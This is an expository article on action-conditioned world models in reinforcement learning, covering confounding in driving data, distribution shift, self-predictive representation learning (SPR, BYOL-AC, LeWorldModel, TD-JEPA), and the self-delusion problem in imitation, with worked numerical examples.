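# World models that predict the effects of actions in reinforcement learning, and whether they make planning safer

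## Describing what happens and predicting what an action will do

A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment changes over time. An agent, such as a robot or a self-driving car, can use one to predict what an action will do before taking it. Control engineers were already choosing actions with predictive models by the 1960s and 1970s, but they mostly wrote the equations of motion by hand. A world model is instead a neural network trained on recorded sequences of observations, usually video, to predict what comes next from what came before.

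Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and systems that output actions along with future images. Some models predict only what will come next, while others take a proposed action as an input and predict what will come next if the agent takes it. This difference matters a great deal for planning. A model trained only on dashcam video can become very good at predicting what comes next and still be no help to a driver deciding whether to brake.

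### States, policies and latent states

Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect rewards. At each time step the environment is in a state, s, which for a car would include the position and speed of everything nearby. The agent takes an action, a, and the environment moves to the next state. The agent then receives a reward, a number that scores its progress on the task. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy that produced the training data, often a human expert's, is called the behaviour policy.

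Agents rarely observe the environment's full state, s. A camera image, for example, can leave out a pedestrian behind a van. An encoder, which is another neural network, compresses one or more observations into a short list of numbers called the latent state, z. Zhu warns against confusing z with s, because z is the network's summary of the environment and may omit things that turn out to matter.

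A small recent system shows how the parts fit together. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained an encoder and a predictor jointly on video frames and the actions that accompanied them:

z = enc(observation)

next z ≈ pred(z, a)

The two networks have about 15 million parameters and train on a single graphics processor in a few hours. To predict more than one step ahead, the predictor takes its own output and the next action as its next input. A chain of these predictions is called a rollout. Errors accumulate over a rollout because every prediction after the first starts from a state that is already slightly wrong.

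Systems like this are called "self-predictive", a name that goes back to *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020). In that paper, an agent predicts its own future latent states, meaning the encoder's outputs for future observations. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) defines the term more precisely. The latent state and the action must together be enough to predict the expected reward and the probability of each next latent state, so that knowing the rest of the agent's history would not improve these predictions. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues use "self-prediction" differently, for agents that forecast their own actions as well as their surroundings, partly to handle games against opponents who are also forecasting them. The world models discussed here are self-predictive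 only in the latent-state sense and need not forecast their own behaviour.

### Planning inside the model

Given a predictor that accepts actions, planning becomes a search. In LeWorldModel the user supplies an image of the goal, the encoder turns it into a goal latent state, and the cost of a plan is the squared distance between that goal and the latent state at the end of the plan's rollout. The planner wants the action sequence with the lowest cost. A common way to look for it is the cross-entropy method:

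1. Draw many action sequences at random from a bell-curve distribution.
2. Roll each one out in the world model and compute its cost.
3. Keep the few cheapest.
4. Move and narrow the bell curve to fit those few, then draw again.

In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), the planner evaluates 300 action sequences per round and keeps the best 10, for 15 rounds, which comes to 4,500 rollouts for one decision. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) points out that this method treats the world model as a black box. It needs only a score for each plan, so it works with any predictor, but it has no independent check on whether the scores are right.

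The agent then executes only the start of the chosen sequence, takes a new observation and plans again. This loop is called model-predictive control (MPC). Each new observation replaces a predicted state with a measured one, so the error accumulated in the last rollout doesn't carry over into the next plan. MPC offers less protection when the first action is itself a mistake.

### The drivers who always brake

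Write T(next | s, a) for the probability of each next state when the agent takes action a in state s. This is the per-action transition, and an action-conditioned predictor tries to learn it. Someone who watches the behaviour policy π at work, without taking note of the actions, gets a different quantity:

T^π(next | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(next | s, a)

Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024) define both this way in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*. T^π is an average over actions, weighted by how likely the behaviour policy is to choose each one. A descriptive predictor, which forecasts what happens next if the behaviour policy continues unchanged, learns T^π.

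Suppose the training data record human drivers approaching an obstacle. They brake 98% of the time. The risk of collision is 1% if they brake and 50% if they do not. The descriptive predictor's figure for the risk of collision is then

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0198,

or about 2%. As a description this is correct, and an insurer pricing these drivers would want exactly this number. A planner considering not braking needs the other one, 50%, and 2% is too low by a factor of 25.

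The descriptive predictor gives a 2% chance of collision whichever action the planner is considering, which is a worse problem than the size of the error. Because braking and not braking appear equally safe, any small reward for arriving sooner will make the planner choose not to brake. The 2% also depends partly on how often the drivers braked. If they had braked only 90% of the time, the same road with the same obstacle would yield 5.9%. The figure therefore becomes wrong once a planner that brakes differently controls the car, which is when someone would want to use it.

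The obvious fix is to add the action as an input, but this works only as well as the data allow. In 10,000 recorded approaches, 200 drivers failed to brake and 100 of them crashed, which is enough to estimate the 50% crash rate reasonably well. If every driver had braked, the data could not be used to estimate the crash rate without braking, however many approaches were recorded. Coverage is how much of the space of state-action combinations the data contain.

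Real driving data come close to that extreme. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two existing video models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a crash. Each model had to continue the scene from half a second before impact. Both accept the car's intended path as an input, but the crash appeared in only 9% of Vista's continuations and 12% of GEM's. Often the car in the generated video slowed or stopped instead of following the path the researchers had supplied, and sometimes the other vehicle faded from view. A third model, which the researchers had trained on ordinary driving and thousands of accident clips, produced the crash in 86% of scenes. On uneventful clips from the same accident collection, it produced a crash 8% of the time, compared with 2% for the other two, so it was not simply generating crashes everywhere. The comparison favors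 the new model somewhat, because its training videos and the test scenes came from one collection, but it does show how much the lack of crashes in their training data had hurt the other models' predictions.

The same team checked whether this changes decisions. They drove a research van towards a pedestrian dummy in six trials, then had the models, which did not control the van, rank continuing against braking at recorded moments. Once the dummy had begun to cross, ranking by Vista's predictions favoured braking only 30% of the time. The model with accident training favoured it every time, but also favoured braking prematurely at three of 30 earlier moments. The result follows the same arithmetic as the braking example, with camera footage from a real road. *ReSim* (2025) reports the same weakness in models that had learned only from safe expert driving, and addresses it by adding dangerous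 manoeuvres from a simulator.

### Setting an action and observing one

A second gap, between observing an action *a* and intervening to set it, can remain even when the model takes the action as an input and the data contain plenty of examples of every action. Statisticians write the intervention as do(*a*). Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, explain the difference with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Conditioning on *a* means selecting the recorded cases in which *a* happened, along with whatever made it happen. The intervention do(*a*) means deleting every arrow that leads into the action and setting the action from outside, while the rest of the diagram stays the same. In their example, people who have just seen a doctor are more likely to be ill than other people, but sending a random person to the doctor does not make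 that person ill.

For a planner, let u stand for anything about the situation that the state description s leaves out. Then

P(next | s, do(a)) = Σᵤ P(u | s) · P(next | s, a, u).

Ordinary conditioning has the same form, except that the weight P(u | s) becomes P(u | s, a) because the action counts as evidence about u. A human driver who does not brake may have recognised the obstacle as a plastic bag, but a planner learns nothing about the obstacle by deciding not to brake. An unseen factor that influences both the action and its outcome, such as what the obstacle is, is called a confounder. It can make the estimated risk too high or too low.

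Schulte and Poupart show that the two quantities agree when s includes everything that directly influenced the choice of action. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) states this condition for driving logs, where the logged action must carry no information about the world beyond what the model already has from the history. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) adds the requirement from the braking example that the data contain enough instances of the action. A model can be called intervention-aware if its predictions stay correct when the planner, rather than the behaviour policy, picks the action. Such a model needs the action as an input, but having that input does not guarantee correct predictions, and a network can learn to ignore it almost entirely.

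### When use differs from training

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those an agent meets in use. Three kinds of distribution shift can cause errors in different parts of a world model.

A change in appearance, such as low light on the same road or an obstacle in a new colour, does not affect the physics, so the true transition T stays the same. The risk is that the encoder maps a familiar situation to an unfamiliar latent state.

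When the dynamics change, T itself is different. On ice, the same pressure on the brake pedal no longer stops the car. A predictor that learned dry roads perfectly is now wrong, and a single image may not reveal the change. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a software platform for testing world models in simulation, lets experimenters vary appearance (colours, lighting and textures) separately from dynamics (masses and friction).

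New combinations are harder to spot, because nothing in the scene looks odd. The car has often been ten metres from an obstacle, and it has often accelerated hard, but the training data never contain both at once. In the formal definition given in *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), each factor of the state and each action lies within the range that the training data cover, but the joint combination does not, and T is unchanged. *AnyGoal* stresses that two predictors can make the same predictions on every training example and different ones for new combinations, so accuracy on data like the training data cannot show which of them to trust.

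The planner causes this last kind of shift itself, even if the environment stays the same. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the purpose of learning from a fixed dataset is to find a policy that acts differently from, and preferably better than, the one in the data. A planner that only proposed what the behaviour policy would have done would avoid the shift, but it could not improve on that policy.

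Choosing the plan with the best predicted score adds to the problem, because it favours plans whose scores are too high. Suppose that 300 candidate plans are equally good and that the model's score for each is off by an independent random error. The best-scoring plan will appear better than it is by nearly three standard deviations of that error. Real errors are less regular than this, but the effect can be measured. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared how far from the goal a plan ended in a simulator with how far the world model had predicted. When the planner adjusted actions by following the slope of the predicted cost, the gap between the two widened as optimisation went on, because the plans improved in the model but not in the simulator. With the cross-entropy method there was practically no gap. The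 test used a simple simulated maze, so it does not show that the cross-entropy method is safe in general, but the choice of search method evidently matters as well as the choice of model.

### What would count as safer

Lower prediction error is the easiest improvement to report, but it is one of the less informative about safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer safety, because a prediction does harm only through the decision it leads to. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) similarly distinguishes forecasting what is likely from justifying confidence that a system will stay within acceptable bounds. Testing whether planning is safer requires dividing "safer planning" into outcomes that an experiment can count.

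Executing an agent's plans is the only reliable way to find out how often it still completes its task under shift, when conditions differ from training. Maes and colleagues used their stable-worldmodel platform to compare the prediction errors of successful and failed plans on a simulated block-pushing task, with 256 runs at each of four levels of shift. The two sets of errors largely overlapped.

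Another measure is safety violations, such as collisions. Researchers often track these with a safety cost, a number assigned to harmful events and kept separate from the reward. If the two were combined into a single score, enough progress could offset a crash. Keeping them separate also distinguishes safety from task success, since a robot that never moves has no violations but completes no tasks.

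Another difficulty is knowing when a prediction cannot be trusted, which requires distinguishing randomness in the environment from uncertainty due to a lack of data. A model might predict a 50% risk of a crash because half of the cars that took an action crashed, or because no car in the data ever took it, and the two cases call for different responses. Errors due to a lack of data do seem to be detectable. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model on 427 hours of simulated tasks and found that its rollouts went wrong mainly where the data was thin, and that simple signals could predict where. *MEND* (2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.80 for this kind of detection, meaning that the detector ranks a random bad prediction as more suspect than a random good one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful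 for prompting an agent to slow down or hand over control, but hardly enough for a monitor that has to work alone. An agent that stops whenever a prediction looks doubtful will commit fewer violations, but false alarms will also make it finish fewer of its tasks.

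## Learning by predicting one's own future representation

Training an encoder is difficult because nobody can supply the correct latent state. A recorded video shows which frame came next, but not which list of numbers the encoder should have produced for it. One solution is to train a network to rebuild the image from the latent state, so that the pixels serve as the correct answer. Much of the network's capacity then goes to leaves, shadows and carpet patterns, because they fill most of the picture. Self-predictive learning instead uses the encoder's own output for the next frame as the correct answer. This avoids reconstructing pixels, but the encoder now helps set its own training target.

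### One training step

Take one recorded transition, made up of an observation, the agent's action and the observation that followed. A training step uses it like this:

1. The encoder turns the first observation into a latent state, z.
2. The predictor takes z and the action, a, and outputs a guess at the next latent state.
3. The encoder, or a slightly older copy of it, turns the second observation into the latent state z′, which is the target.
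4. A loss function measures the distance between the guess and the target.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the predictor and the encoder to shrink that distance.

Most versions restrict step 5. The algorithm treats z′ as a fixed list of numbers, as if it had come from outside, and never adjusts the encoder to bring the target closer to the guess. Programmers call this a stop-gradient and write it sg:

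loss = ‖ pred(z, a) − sg(z′) ‖²

To train for longer rollouts, researchers add up the errors over several predicted steps.

Guo, Avila Pires and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning*, built an early version of this method for an agent that had to learn 30 tasks at once. The agent compresses its past observations and actions into an internal state. From that state and a list of upcoming actions, it predicts the latent states of observations up to 20 steps ahead. A second predictor works in reverse, from the latent state of an observation to the agent's internal state at that moment, which trains the latent states to encode information about the agent's history. For example, if a door can only be unlocked with a key, every history that ends at the unlocked door includes finding the key, so the door's latent state can only predict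 that history if it carries information about the key.

The 30 tasks were navigation and puzzle games in simulated 3D rooms. The agent scored higher with these two predictions than with any of three other training aids, one of which predicted whole images. Predicting further ahead improved the score, but with diminishing gains. When the researchers switched off the reverse predictor, so that the targets were random summaries of the observations, predicting further ahead made no difference.

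### Collapse and how to prevent it

If an encoder maps every observation to the same latent state, the prediction is always right and the loss is zero, but the latent state contains no information about the observation. This failure is called collapse, and it has milder forms. If the encoder halves all its outputs, the squared error falls to a quarter, although the predictions are no better relative to the spread of the targets. Features can also become near-copies of one another, so that 50 numbers carry only as much information as five.

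*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explains why the stop-gradient helps, using a simplified system with a finite number of states and a linear encoder and predictor. In this system, the features cannot collapse if training uses a stop-gradient and the predictor learns so much faster than the encoder that it is always the best one for the current features. With the best predictor in place, rescaling or remixing the current features cannot reduce the remaining error, so any further change to the encoder is at right angles to the features it already has. This rotates the features without shrinking them or pushing them together, so features that start out different stay different. On small, randomly generated environments, the features drifted together when the researchers removed either condition. Real systems roughly meet the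 second condition, because their predictors tend to be smaller than their encoders and so learn faster.

*Bridging State and History Representations* extended this result to predictors that take actions as inputs, again for linear systems, and then tested ordinary neural networks. In simulations of walking and running robots, the latent state had 50 numbers, each carrying separate information at the start. When the training algorithm could also adjust the target, many of the numbers became redundant and the agents collected less reward. The stop-gradient mostly prevented this. On 20 grid-world puzzles with rare rewards, the stop-gradient was not enough, and only agents with a slowly updated target network kept their features distinct.

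A target network is a second copy of the encoder that produces the targets and lags behind the original:

target ← τ · target + (1 − τ) · encoder

With τ = 0.99, each update moves the copy 1% of the way towards the current encoder. With τ = 0, the copy is the current encoder, and only the stop-gradient remains. Maes and colleagues object that training with a slowly updated copy or a stop-gradient does not, in general, minimise a well-defined quantity. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that training is going well.

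Their LeWorldModel uses the other main remedy, a regulariser, which is an extra term in the loss that penalises uninformative latent states directly. Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, describe two. VICReg penalises any feature that varies too little across a batch of observations and any pair of features that are correlated. SIGReg, the one in LeWorldModel, projects the batch of latent states onto random directions (1,024 of them in LeWorldModel) and penalises departures from a bell curve along each. A constant encoder would produce a spike in every direction, and the penalty would be large. The whole loss is then

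loss = prediction error + 0.1 × SIGReg

with no stop-gradient and no target network. LeWorldModel belongs to the joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict latent states and never reconstruct pixels. The closest earlier JEPA had a seven-term loss with six settings to tune, where LeWorldModel has one. The bell curve fits poorly when the environment is very simple. Maes and colleagues suspect this is why LeWorldModel did worse than older methods in a two-room maze, where the agent's position takes two numbers and the latent state has 192.

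### SPR and its Atari score

*Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* presents a method, SPR, that takes its targets from a copy of the encoder and has no reverse predictor. During training, the predictor runs five steps ahead, using the actions the agent took. The loss at each step depends only on the angle between the prediction and the target, not their lengths, so the network cannot reduce it by shrinking its outputs. SPR doubles this loss and adds it to the loss of Rainbow, an existing game-playing agent that learns how much reward to expect from each action.

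The researchers tested it on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of play per game. That is about two hours, when the usual allowance was 39 days. On their scale, 0 is random play and 1 is a human expert with a similar amount of practice. SPR's median score was 0.415, compared with 0.268 for the best earlier method, and it beat the human on seven games. They then changed one part at a time:

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
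|---|---|---|
| SPR, predicting five steps ahead | 0.704 | 0.415 |
| Predicting one step ahead | 0.570 | 0.301 |
| Matching two altered copies of the same frame, with no prediction | 0.507 | 0.271 |
| No self-prediction | 0.480 | 0.346 |
| Squared distance in place of the angle | 0.047 | 0.040 |

All five agents trained on randomly shifted and recoloured frames, which accounts for part of SPR's lead over earlier methods. The fair comparison is with the agent that had no self-prediction, which had a median score of 0.346 against SPR's 0.415. Predicting only one step ahead raised the mean but lowered the median. The researchers warn that a handful of games determine the median, so the mean may be the better guide here. Letting the training algorithm adjust the prediction targets cut the median to 0.278.

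Squared distance does not always cause collapse, though the last row might suggest that it does. LeWorldModel uses it successfully with its regulariser, and the agents in *Bridging State and History Representations* use it successfully with a slowly updated target. Whether an encoder collapses seems to depend on the combination of loss, target and regulariser.

SPR's score was a record in 2020 and is now mainly of historical interest. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) built on the same loss to prepare an encoder before the agent starts on a task. The SPR paper left planning with the learned predictor to future work. EfficientZero (2021) and TD-MPC (2022) both train a self-predictive model together with a reward predictor and use them to plan.

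### Two uses for the predictor

SPR uses its predictor only during training, to improve the encoder. During play, the agent takes the action from which it expects the most reward, without using the predictor. The predictor's errors therefore matter little as long as the encoder's features are useful. In a planner, however, every prediction error affects the score of a plan, so high game scores for an agent like SPR are weak evidence that its predictor would work well for planning.

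LeWorldModel trains a predictor for planning without using rewards, so the prediction error and the regulariser determine what the latent state contains. Because the planner measures its distance from the goal in latent space, it can't take account of anything the encoder leaves out. Maes and colleagues tested what the latent state contained by training small networks to read physical quantities off it in a simulated block-pushing task. Linear readouts had a correlation of 0.99 with the block's true position and 0.90 with its true angle. When they turned the rollouts for a simulated robot arm back into images, the general layout was right but finer details, such as the angle of the gripper, were partly lost. A planner using this model would struggle to avoid a danger that depended on the gripper's exact angle.

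Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, use self-prediction in a way that fits neither description. Their predictor looks at the long-run consequences of taking an action and then following a given policy. Give each policy a label, w, and let F(z, a, w) be the sum of all the latent states that follow, with each later one counting for less by a factor γ. Training pushes the predictor towards

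F(z, a, w) = z′ + γ · F(z′, a′, w),

where a′ is the action that policy w would take next. The right-hand side needs only one recorded step, and the predictor supplies the rest of the sum itself. Reinforcement learning researchers call this temporal-difference learning, hence the "TD" in the name.

F is useful because many rewards are, at least roughly, weighted sums of features. If the reward in a state is w · z, the total future reward is w · F, and the agent can pick the action that makes w · F largest. For a new task, the agent estimates w from example states and their rewards. It already has a policy for those weights, so it does not need to search through action sequences. The full method has two encoders, one for the details needed for control, such as a robot's joint positions, and one for the features that define tasks, such as the layout of a building. To prevent collapse, it combines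 target networks with a regulariser that keeps features distinct. Bagatella and colleagues report that the method matches or beats earlier ones on simulated movement, navigation and manipulation tasks.

The action a′ in the formula comes from the policy under evaluation and may differ from the recorded action. TD-JEPA therefore uses the behaviour policy's data to estimate what would happen under a different policy. The data must still cover the actions that policy would take, because if they contain nothing like a′ in that state, the predictor's value for it is an extrapolation, which training then uses as a target.

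### Which features training keeps

A latent state has room for only so many features. Which ones it keeps depends partly on whether the predictor takes the action as an input, and Khetarpal and colleagues worked out how. They compared two losses, both named after BYOL ("bootstrap your own latent"), an earlier method for learning from images:

BYOL-Π: ‖ P z − sg(z′) ‖²

BYOL-AC: ‖ Pₐ z − sg(z′) ‖²

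BYOL-Π trains a single matrix, P, for the whole dataset. P is a descriptive predictor of T^π, the transition averaged over the actions of policy π. BYOL-AC trains a separate matrix, Pₐ, for each action a to predict that action's transition, Tₐ.

The theorems use eigenvectors. A feature here is a number attached to every state. It is an eigenvector of a transition if its expected value after one step is its current value multiplied by a constant, the eigenvalue. An eigenvalue near 1 means that the feature persists, and one near −1 means that it reliably switches sign. An eigenvalue of 0 means that the feature's current value doesn't help predict its next one. The square of the eigenvalue therefore measures how predictable the feature is.

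Khetarpal and colleagues make six assumptions:

- The features start out at right angles to each other and equal in length.
- Every state is equally common in the data.
- The averaged transition T^π is symmetric, meaning that going from one state to another is as likely as going back.
- The behaviour policy picks every action equally often, whatever the state.
- The transition for each action is symmetric too.
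- All actions share the same eigenvectors, though the eigenvalues may differ.

Symmetry is the least plausible of these assumptions, since a cup is more likely to fall off a table than to end up back on it. The researchers call the assumption strong and impractical, but when they dropped it in small simulations, training still tended to move in the predicted direction.

Under these assumptions, and with room for k features, the best solution for BYOL-Π is the top k eigenvectors of (T^π)². This part is due to Tang and colleagues. For BYOL-AC it is the top k eigenvectors of the average of Tₐ² over the actions. In other words, BYOL-Π averages a feature's eigenvalues over the actions and then squares the result, while BYOL-AC squares them first and then averages. Since the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance,

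BYOL-AC score = BYOL-Π score + variance of the eigenvalue across actions.

The extra term is large for features that behave differently depending on what the agent does.

The theorems describe the best solution, but training may not find it. Tang and colleagues give an example in which the environment has two states and switches between them 90% of the time, and the representation has room for only one feature. From some starting points, training settles on a feature that is not an eigenvector.

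### A lamp and a cloud

Suppose an environment has two binary variables, x for whether a lamp is on and y for whether a cloud covers the sun. The lamp changes state with probability 0.95 if the agent presses the switch and 0.05 if the agent doesn't. y changes with probability 0.25 whatever the agent does. The two variables change independently, and the behaviour policy presses the switch half the time.

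If we code each variable as +1 or −1, a variable that flips with probability p has the eigenvalue 1 − 2p. The cloud's eigenvalue is 0.5 under both actions. The lamp's is 0.9 when the agent leaves the switch alone and −0.9 when the agent presses it.

| Feature | Eigenvalue, no press | Eigenvalue, press | BYOL-Π score | BYOL-AC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp, x | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
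| Cloud, y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Product, x · y | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.2025 |

Both losses keep the constant feature, which is the same in every state and so contains no information. If there is room for one more feature, BYOL-Π keeps the cloud and BYOL-AC keeps the lamp. When the switch is ignored, the lamp changes state half the time, seemingly at random. BYOL-Π, which averages over the policy, therefore drops the only thing the agent controls in this environment, so a planner using its features could not represent the goal of turning on the lamp.

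The outcome also depends on the behaviour policy that collected the data. Khetarpal and colleagues note that this policy may favour some actions as long as it does so equally in every state. If it presses the switch only 10% of the time, the lamp's average eigenvalue is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.72, and its BYOL-Π score is about 0.52, so BYOL-Π now keeps the lamp as well. The BYOL-AC score stays at 0.81 for any mixture of the two actions.

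A model that takes the action as an input can still fail to represent what the action changes. If the example also included a wall whose position varied between episodes but never changed within one, the wall's eigenvalue would be 1 under both actions. Its score would therefore be 1, and it would displace the lamp under either loss. Something similar may have happened in an experiment by Terver and colleagues. They trained an action-conditioned JEPA in a simulated two-room maze where the position of the wall was random, and its plans reached the goal 97% of the time. One term in its loss trained a small network to infer the action from two consecutive latent states, which is possible only if those states record what the action changed. Without that term, success fell to 1%, even with the penalties against constant and duplicate features still in place. The researchers attribute the failure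 to spurious correlations in the randomised maze.

*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) reports a related benefit for models that infer actions from pairs of video frames. In a linear version, changes unrelated to the agent made learning fail. Learning succeeded when the model was also trained to predict action labels, which were provided for only 1% of the data.

### Testing the theory

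Khetarpal and colleagues first checked the theory on 100 random environments with ten states and four actions, using representations of four features. They measured how well each method's features reproduced quantities that agents need. For the expected total reward from a state, BYOL-Π was slightly better, with an error of 6.32 against 6.48 for BYOL-AC. For the expected reward after a particular action, BYOL-AC's error was 8.01 against 8.31 for BYOL-Π, a difference well within the uncertainty. The gap was clearest for the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average. BYOL-AC's error there was 0.61 against 0.76. This fits the variance relation, because features that respond to actions should help in comparing them.

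A separate test measured how far the learned features moved after a slight change to the behaviour policy. BYOL-AC's features moved least in 76% to 91% of runs, depending on the starting policy.

They then added each loss to two ordinary learning agents. With V-MPO, which adjusts its policy directly, they used four grid-world tasks that involved finding keys, remembering objects and passing through rooms. BYOL-AC did better than BYOL-Π on three of these tasks and about as well on the fourth. With DQN, which learns the expected reward of each action, BYOL-AC did better at balancing a pole and driving a car out of a valley, and equally well at swinging up a two-part pendulum. They also tried a loss that keeps only the variance term, which is the difference between the other two losses. It gave the most accurate advantages in the small random environments but did poorly on all four grid-world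 tasks, because it discards features that matter whatever the agent does.

These are small simulated tasks, and neither agent planned with its predictor. The results show that action-conditioned training gives better features for choosing actions. Khetarpal and colleagues leave evaluating the quality of the learned dynamics for planning to future work.

### When self-prediction helps

*Bridging State and History Representations* compared three kinds of agent that differed only in how they learned their features. The first learned them from rewards alone. The other two also learned by predicting, one its next latent state and the other its next observation. In the simulated robot tasks, the researchers added between 16 and 256 inputs of pure noise. As the noise grew, the agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than those that predicted latent states, because they also had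 to predict the noise. The agents that learned from rewards alone did worse still, which surprised the researchers because those agents didn't have to predict the noise. With 128 noise inputs, all three kinds did badly at controlling a four-legged robot.

This distraction was easy for self-prediction to ignore because the noise was new at every step. In the terms of the lamp example, its eigenvalue is 0, so the encoder discards it first. Background traffic or a drifting cloud is partly predictable, so the theory suggests that a self-predictive encoder may well keep it.

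The ranking changed on the 20 grid-world puzzles, where the observations were clean and a reward came only at the end. Predicting observations worked best, self-prediction came second, and learning from rewards alone came last. *Bridging State and History Representations* suggests considering self-prediction for noisy tasks and observation prediction when rewards are rare.

*When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) reaches a compatible conclusion from a linear analysis. Self-prediction works well as an addition to learning from rewards, but reconstructing observations can give more useful features when there is no other training signal. LeWorldModel uses self-prediction without rewards and relies on its regulariser to make up for their absence.

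*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), which describes a method for training policies, reports that adding self-prediction was crucial in some environments and harmful in others, and advises users to test it on their own task. *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* found that predictive losses helped small networks most. This is plausible if the losses mainly affect which features a network with limited capacity represents. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists alternatives to self-prediction that can also improve an encoder, such as predicting rewards, the end of an episode, or random features of future observations after random actions.

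Randomness in the environment causes a different problem, which matters more for planning than for shaping features. The predictor that minimises squared error outputs the average of the possible next latent states. If an action leads to a crash half the time, the prediction lies midway between the latent states for a crash and a clear road, and may resemble neither. *Bridging State and History Representations* proves that the squared loss targets only this average, whereas a predictor that outputs probabilities can target the whole distribution. The squared loss still did at least as well in the tests with noise, but those tests measured reward, and the average may be enough to earn it. A planner that must weigh a small chance of a serious accident also needs the spread of outcomes around the average, which LeWorldModel's predictor does not output.

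## When an action is mistaken for evidence

A predictor can give every possible outcome a probability that matches its training data and still mislead a planner if the data leave out a confounder that guided whoever produced them. A model that imitates an expert may treat an action it generated itself as if the expert had chosen it, and so assign certainty to things it has never observed. The data may also give the wrong figures for an action's effect, in which case even an agent that keeps its own actions apart from the expert's will plan badly. These two errors can produce the same false numbers, but they have to be fixed separately.

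### The prize and the frog

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain the imitation error with two closed boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. Here θ is the number of the box with the prize, and a is the number of the box the expert opens. The model trains on many recorded rounds, which show the opened box and its contents but not θ.

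As a forecaster of the expert's rounds, the model is faultless. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of ½. When the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule settles where the prize is:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the chances that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is there and when it isn't. The chance of finding the prize follows:

P(prize | a = 1) = 1 × P(θ = 1 | a = 1) + 0 × P(θ = 2 | a = 1) = 1

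Now suppose the model has to choose a box. It has no access to θ, so it samples from its forecast of the expert, which amounts to tossing a coin. If it then conditions on that choice as before, the formula gives a 100% chance of a prize, whichever box was chosen. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

A coin toss has nothing to do with where the prize is, so its result should leave the odds alone. The intervention do(a) expresses this by deleting the arrow from θ to the action:

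P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

This calculation depends on the direction of the arrows. If a host secretly moved the prize into whichever box the player chose, opening box 1 would determine θ, and P(prize | do(a = 1)) would be 1. A player who chose at random in that game would leave the same records as the expert in the original game, so we could not tell from the records which formula applies, however many rounds they covered.

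### Learning only from what an action produces

The fix that Ortega and colleagues propose is to enter the model's past actions as interventions and its observations as ordinary evidence. After the model takes action a and observes o, the two ways of updating are:

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the evidence that the action would supply if the expert had chosen it. To pick its next action, the model draws a value of θ from its updated probabilities and does what the expert would do if that value were correct. This procedure is Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying new actions against repeating good ones. Under broad conditions, the resulting policy converges to the expert's.

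The factor can outweigh a good deal of real evidence. In a demonstration with five slot machines, the best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the agent tries machine 3. Its probability of being the best machine was 20% beforehand, and afterwards it is:

| Result of the pull | Conditioning on the action | Intervening |
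|---|---|---|
| Win | 82% | 43% |
| Loss | 33% | 8% |

A loss on machine 3 should lower the agent's probability that machine 3 is the best, and with the intervention formula it does. With conditioning, the probability rises, because the agent treats its own choice of machine 3 as if an expert had made it. An expert is six times as likely to pick machine 3 if it is the best, while a loss is only three times as likely if it isn't, so the spurious evidence from the choice outweighs the real evidence from the loss.

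Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for 20 rounds. In one of the conditioning runs, the agent played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. In another it played mostly machine 2, and it settled on the best machine only in the remaining run. In all three runs with interventions, the agent moved to the best machine by the end. Six short runs illustrate the difference but are a weak test of it, although the arithmetic explains the pattern.

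The intervention formula requires a model that includes θ, which a network trained on recordings does not have. Ortega and colleagues show that a network can still learn the right behaviour if an expert is available during training. The network acts, and at every step the expert, who knows θ, says what they would have done in that position. Training moves the network's prediction towards the expert's answer, while the episode continues from the network's own action.

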